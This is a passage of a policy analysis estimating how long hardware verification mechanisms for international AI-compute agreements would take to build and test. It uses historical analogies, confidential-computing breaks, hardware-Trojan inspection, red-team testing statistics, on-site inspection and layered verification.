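The attacker also chooses which part to attack. Suppose a feature depends on ten parts, such as the key, the startup code, the meter and the enclosure, and each has a 95 percent chance of having no usable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the feature has none is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. A specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* similarly says that when a package combines dies from different vendors, its security is largely that of the least secure die.

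This premise is weaker for attacks that an attacker must repeat by hand on every chip. Those attacks are closer to the fuze's situation, because each success yields only one more chip.

### Owners who want the feature to fail

Ships' crews had good reason to report faulty fuzes, and Tuve's engineers could use those reports. But a state that found a way around a license check would keep it secret, so years without a reported failure would be poor evidence that the check worked.

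The US government ran into this problem with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them, so owners had a reason to keep the encryption and disable the investigators' access. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could do this, even though the National Security Agency had designed the system. The government had largely given up on Clipper by 1996, though public opposition probably did more to end it than Blaze's discovery.

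### The record of confidential computing

Confidential computing is the commercial technology most similar to a verification feature, because both have to protect a key and sign true statements on a machine someone else runs. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the record of such hardware mixed at best. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. It also describes a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite the module's high security certification.

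In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the latest confidential computing products from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could also defeat attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on those products as a trust anchor. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the work extended one of two previously published physical attacks on an older generation of Intel processors.

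Intel said its products were never meant to resist this kind of attack. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD took the same position and planned no fix, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack against real targets. The companies' position is reasonable for commercial products. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) explains that commercial products of this type leave out physical protection, and that some customers deal with this by trusting a cloud provider to keep attackers away from the machines. But under a treaty, the cloud provider may be the party suspected of a violation.

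A better device may still be possible, because the poor record partly reflects a lack of effort, which a crash program could change. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Several experts also wanted a separate security module, which Nvidia's accelerators lacked.

Apple's iPhone is a more encouraging case. In the early and mid-2010s, owners commonly broke the protections that control which software an iPhone runs. Publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. But this improvement took much of a decade, even though Apple released new phones every year. States may also have methods that are not public.

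### Flaws that nobody can patch

When engineers improved the fuze, the Navy fired off its older stock and replaced it. But accelerators stay in service for years, and firmware can't repair every flaw in their circuits. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for cryptocurrency researchers, claims that Intel cannot repair the 2025 weakness with microcode.

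The alternative is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A replacement program would probably cost less today, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The same computing power would cost about $44 billion at the roughly $11,000 per H100-equivalent estimated earlier.

The delay may matter more than the cost. Suppose AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and someone discovers an unpatchable flaw 12 months after the first equipped chips ship. About 60 percent of the world's compute then has the feature, but inspectors can't rely on it in any of those chips. If corrected chips take another ten months to arrive, reliable coverage starts from zero in month 22 and reaches half of all compute in month 31. Without the flaw, it would have reached half in month nine.

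### Trusting the design and the factory

Only the Allies had to trust the fuze, but rival states with different fears would all have to trust a treaty chip. The state that owns the chip may suspect a hidden function for spying or sabotage. The state checking the owner's compliance may suspect that the owner arranged a secret way around the verification feature before the chip left the factory.

Ansari considers tampering in the design or at the factory the more serious threat from a state. It can reach an entire production run, while editing circuits one chip at a time in a laboratory is too expensive to do thousands of times. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) likewise finds that hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits, are a more common risk in early design and manufacture than later.

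Inspectors can take a sample of chips apart. Baker and colleagues describe removing the layers one by one, imaging each with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the manufacturer's disclosed design. If a Trojan is in every chip, any one of them will contain it, but inspectors must recognize it among tens of billions of transistors. If it is in only a few chips, they need to take many apart. If it was already in the disclosed design, the images will match and the comparison won't reveal it.

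In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral third parties to carry them out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both factory inspections and checks that new chips contain the required mechanisms as specified.

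There seems to be no published estimate of how long it would take to secure an accelerator against a state. A crash program could buy microscopes and hire analysts, but inspectors can watch manufacture only while it is happening. If states agreed on factory access after the first chips had shipped, they would have to rely on samples to check those chips. They would therefore need to agree on access before volume production, and the negotiations could take longer than making the chip.

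### The programs people forget

Most of the programs cited as precedents succeeded. Even within Operation Warp Speed, a planner who looked only at the two vaccines authorized by January 2021 would miss the four candidates that took longer.

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which backed the proximity fuze, was also responsible for the Mark 14 torpedo. The bureau had developed the torpedo's magnetic exploder in great secrecy and had hardly tested it with live warheads. After the United States entered the war in December 1941, submarine crews reported that torpedoes passed under ships, exploded early or hit without exploding. The bureau at first blamed the crews, but the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder was unreliable, and its backup contact exploder often failed on a direct hit. Each fault made the next harder to detect, and the Navy did not have a dependable torpedo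 until fall 1943.

That was about 21 months of war, with users who badly wanted the weapon to work and told the bureau when it didn't. A verification feature could also have several flaws that hide one another, but its owner would have no reason to report them.

### How long a test would have to last

Suppose red teams attack a feature and never break it. The simplest way to interpret this is to assume that breaks occur at random at a constant rate of λ per team-year. The chance of seeing none in T team-years is then e<sup>−λT</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

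λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one break per five team-years takes 15 team-years of testing without a break. Ten teams would need 18 months. If each team had five people at $400,000 per person-year, the work would cost $30 million, which is trivial for a government. Thirty teams could finish in six months, if there were 30 good enough teams.

A design that meets the standard could easily fail this test. If its true rate were one break per ten team-years, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 15 team-years without a break. After each break, engineers must correct the flaw and, strictly, start a new test, because the old results came from a different device. Suppose ten teams find a flaw in the silicon after nine months, engineers need a month to correct it, and new samples take just over three months.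 Another 18 months of testing would bring the total to about 31 months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years. An 18-month test would leave less than six months for design, so this estimate presumably assumes more teams or much lighter testing.

Passing would also be little evidence that the device could withstand a determined state. The table assumes that the state spends 20 team-years looking for a break, and shows how much testing without finding a break it would take to show that the state's chance of success is below a given level.

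| State's chance of finding a break | Highest acceptable rate per team-year | Clean testing needed | Time for 30 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 0.2 | 15 team-years | 6 months |
| 50% | 0.035 | 87 team-years | 2.9 years |
| 10% | 0.0053 | 570 team-years | 19 years |

To limit the state to a 10 percent chance, the testers would have to put in about 28 times as much effort as the state. No crash program will do that, so most of the confidence has to come from other sources, such as a simple design, mathematical proofs about its most important parts, and long experience with similar devices. A red team is still the best way to find out quickly that a design is bad.

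The formula also depends on assumptions that real attackers may violate:

- It treats the rate as constant. Spectre went unnoticed for nearly 20 years, and then researchers who knew where to look found one related flaw after another.
- It treats the teams as independent, but ten teams with the same training may all try the same things. Ten teams working for 18 months also can't replace one team that spends 15 years developing a new kind of attack.
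- It assumes that the state is no better than the testers. A state may have stolen design files, a specialized laboratory or help from someone at the factory.
- It assumes that the testers' chips are the same as everyone else's. A Trojan could be missing from their samples.

The test doesn't have to delay shipment. Red teams can attack enclosures and existing roots of trust now, and manufacturers can sell chips with the feature while testing continues. But a state can't rely on the feature for its security until the testing is done, and if the test fails, the chips already sold may be useless for verification.

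### Settling for evidence of tampering

Ansari has a good answer to much of this. If a treaty needs only evidence of tampering, a state has to tamper with chips without leaving marks that inspectors can find. Suppose a state has altered 10 percent of its chips, and its technicians leave no visible trace 95 percent of the time. Each chip that inspectors pick at random then has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the cheating, and a sample of 300 has a 78 percent chance. An enclosure that fails to show tampering 95 percent of the time could therefore still be a strong deterrent.

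The calculation no longer holds if the technicians have a method that never leaves marks. Ansari's claim that attacks on individual chips do not scale is also less reassuring since 2025, when university researchers defeated attestation without a state's resources. The claim still seems right for attacks that require editing the silicon.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures could suit cases where inspectors can reach the chips and misuse does not have to be stopped immediately. Their roadmap estimates that such an enclosure would take one to three years. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for protected chips, whether tamper-evident or tamper-proof. Using an enclosure might therefore save up to two years at the slow end, though much of the saving may come from putting the protection around the chip instead of inside it, rather than from accepting tamper evidence.

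### Using people instead of chips

Physical access could save much more time. Scher and Thiergart write that greater access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If the host state let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which every AI chip is in a monitored facility and inspectors have continuing access. If the inspectors can't establish what some machines are doing, the operator switches those machines off and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator cuts power to the whole site. The system doesn't depend on accurate reports from the chips.

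For a treaty that halts AI work at declared sites, physical access could shorten the wait from years to perhaps a few months. It saves less time for a treaty that allows some uses and bans others, because an inspector can see that a machine is running but not what it is computing. Physical access also depends on political consent, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the frontier AI chips it counted, though it had traced 78 percent to an owner. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments that exchanged declarations should do much better. Verification features would not reveal the remaining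 chips, since most hidden chips would not have them.

### Several imperfect layers

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features in the chips, another uses separate devices that tap the network, and a third uses separate sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. If all six were independent and each caught a violation half the time, at least one would catch it 98.4 percent of the time.

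Using several layers of security could greatly reduce the testing. Six layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 98.4 percent, if they fail independently. Suppose red teams test each layer by staging mock violations. Five catches in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that a layer works at least half the time, so testing all six would take 30 exercises. Showing that a single layer was 98.4 percent reliable would take about 190 catches in a row. If each exercise took a month and teams tested the six layers at the same time, they could finish in five months.

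But the layers could fail together, because a small, loyal group might defeat the whistleblower program, the interviews and foreign intelligence at once. If the six layers behaved like three independent ones, the chance of catching a violation would fall to 87.5 percent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, which is a large group to keep quiet, but Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the staff a project needs.

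They expect the three human layers to provide some assurance with little preparation, while the technical layers will probably be evadable until research has advanced substantially. Layering therefore lets a treaty start with the human layers and add each device when it is ready. This doesn't shorten the devices' development, but it allows the first version of each to be less secure.

A separate device can also partly avoid the problem of mutual trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that records cryptographic fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data center. Inspectors can later ask the owner to produce the data behind a fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. Passive optical splitters let each side watch what the other side's equipment sends, so the two sides don't need a processor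 that both trust. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration gateway, a first prototype that would still have to go through red-team testing and production. The gateway could avoid years of argument over who made a security processor, but it needs guards to make sure that no data leaves by another route. It makes a secret training run hard to benefit from, because the results have to leave the building, but it doesn't directly prevent one.

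### AI on both sides

AI could speed up the search for flaws, especially in firmware and in logic that engineers can test before manufacture. Baker and colleagues also think it could make mathematical proofs of security cheaper and practical for more complex designs. If AI made every red team ten times as productive, ten teams could finish a search in under eight weeks that would otherwise take them 18 months.

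The attackers would have the same tools, however. A state that could once do 20 team-years of searching could now do the equivalent of 200. The testers would then need to do ten times as much work to offer the same assurance, which would bring them back to 18 months. AI design tools also create more to check. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) warns that faster design increases the relative burden of design verification, and that using AI in the design process gives attackers new ways in.

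Defenders have the complete design, so they can search it for flaws before attackers do and fix what they find before tape-out. This could plausibly take several months off the testing of firmware and logic. It would save less time on testing for physical attacks, because someone still has to make the samples and work on them in a laboratory.

Attackers gain an advantage after tape-out because the circuits stay the same while AI tools improve. A chip that passed every test in 2028 would have to withstand whatever tools a state had in 2033. Designers can reduce this risk by putting as much of the verification feature as possible into an enclosure or network device that inspectors can replace without replacing the accelerator.
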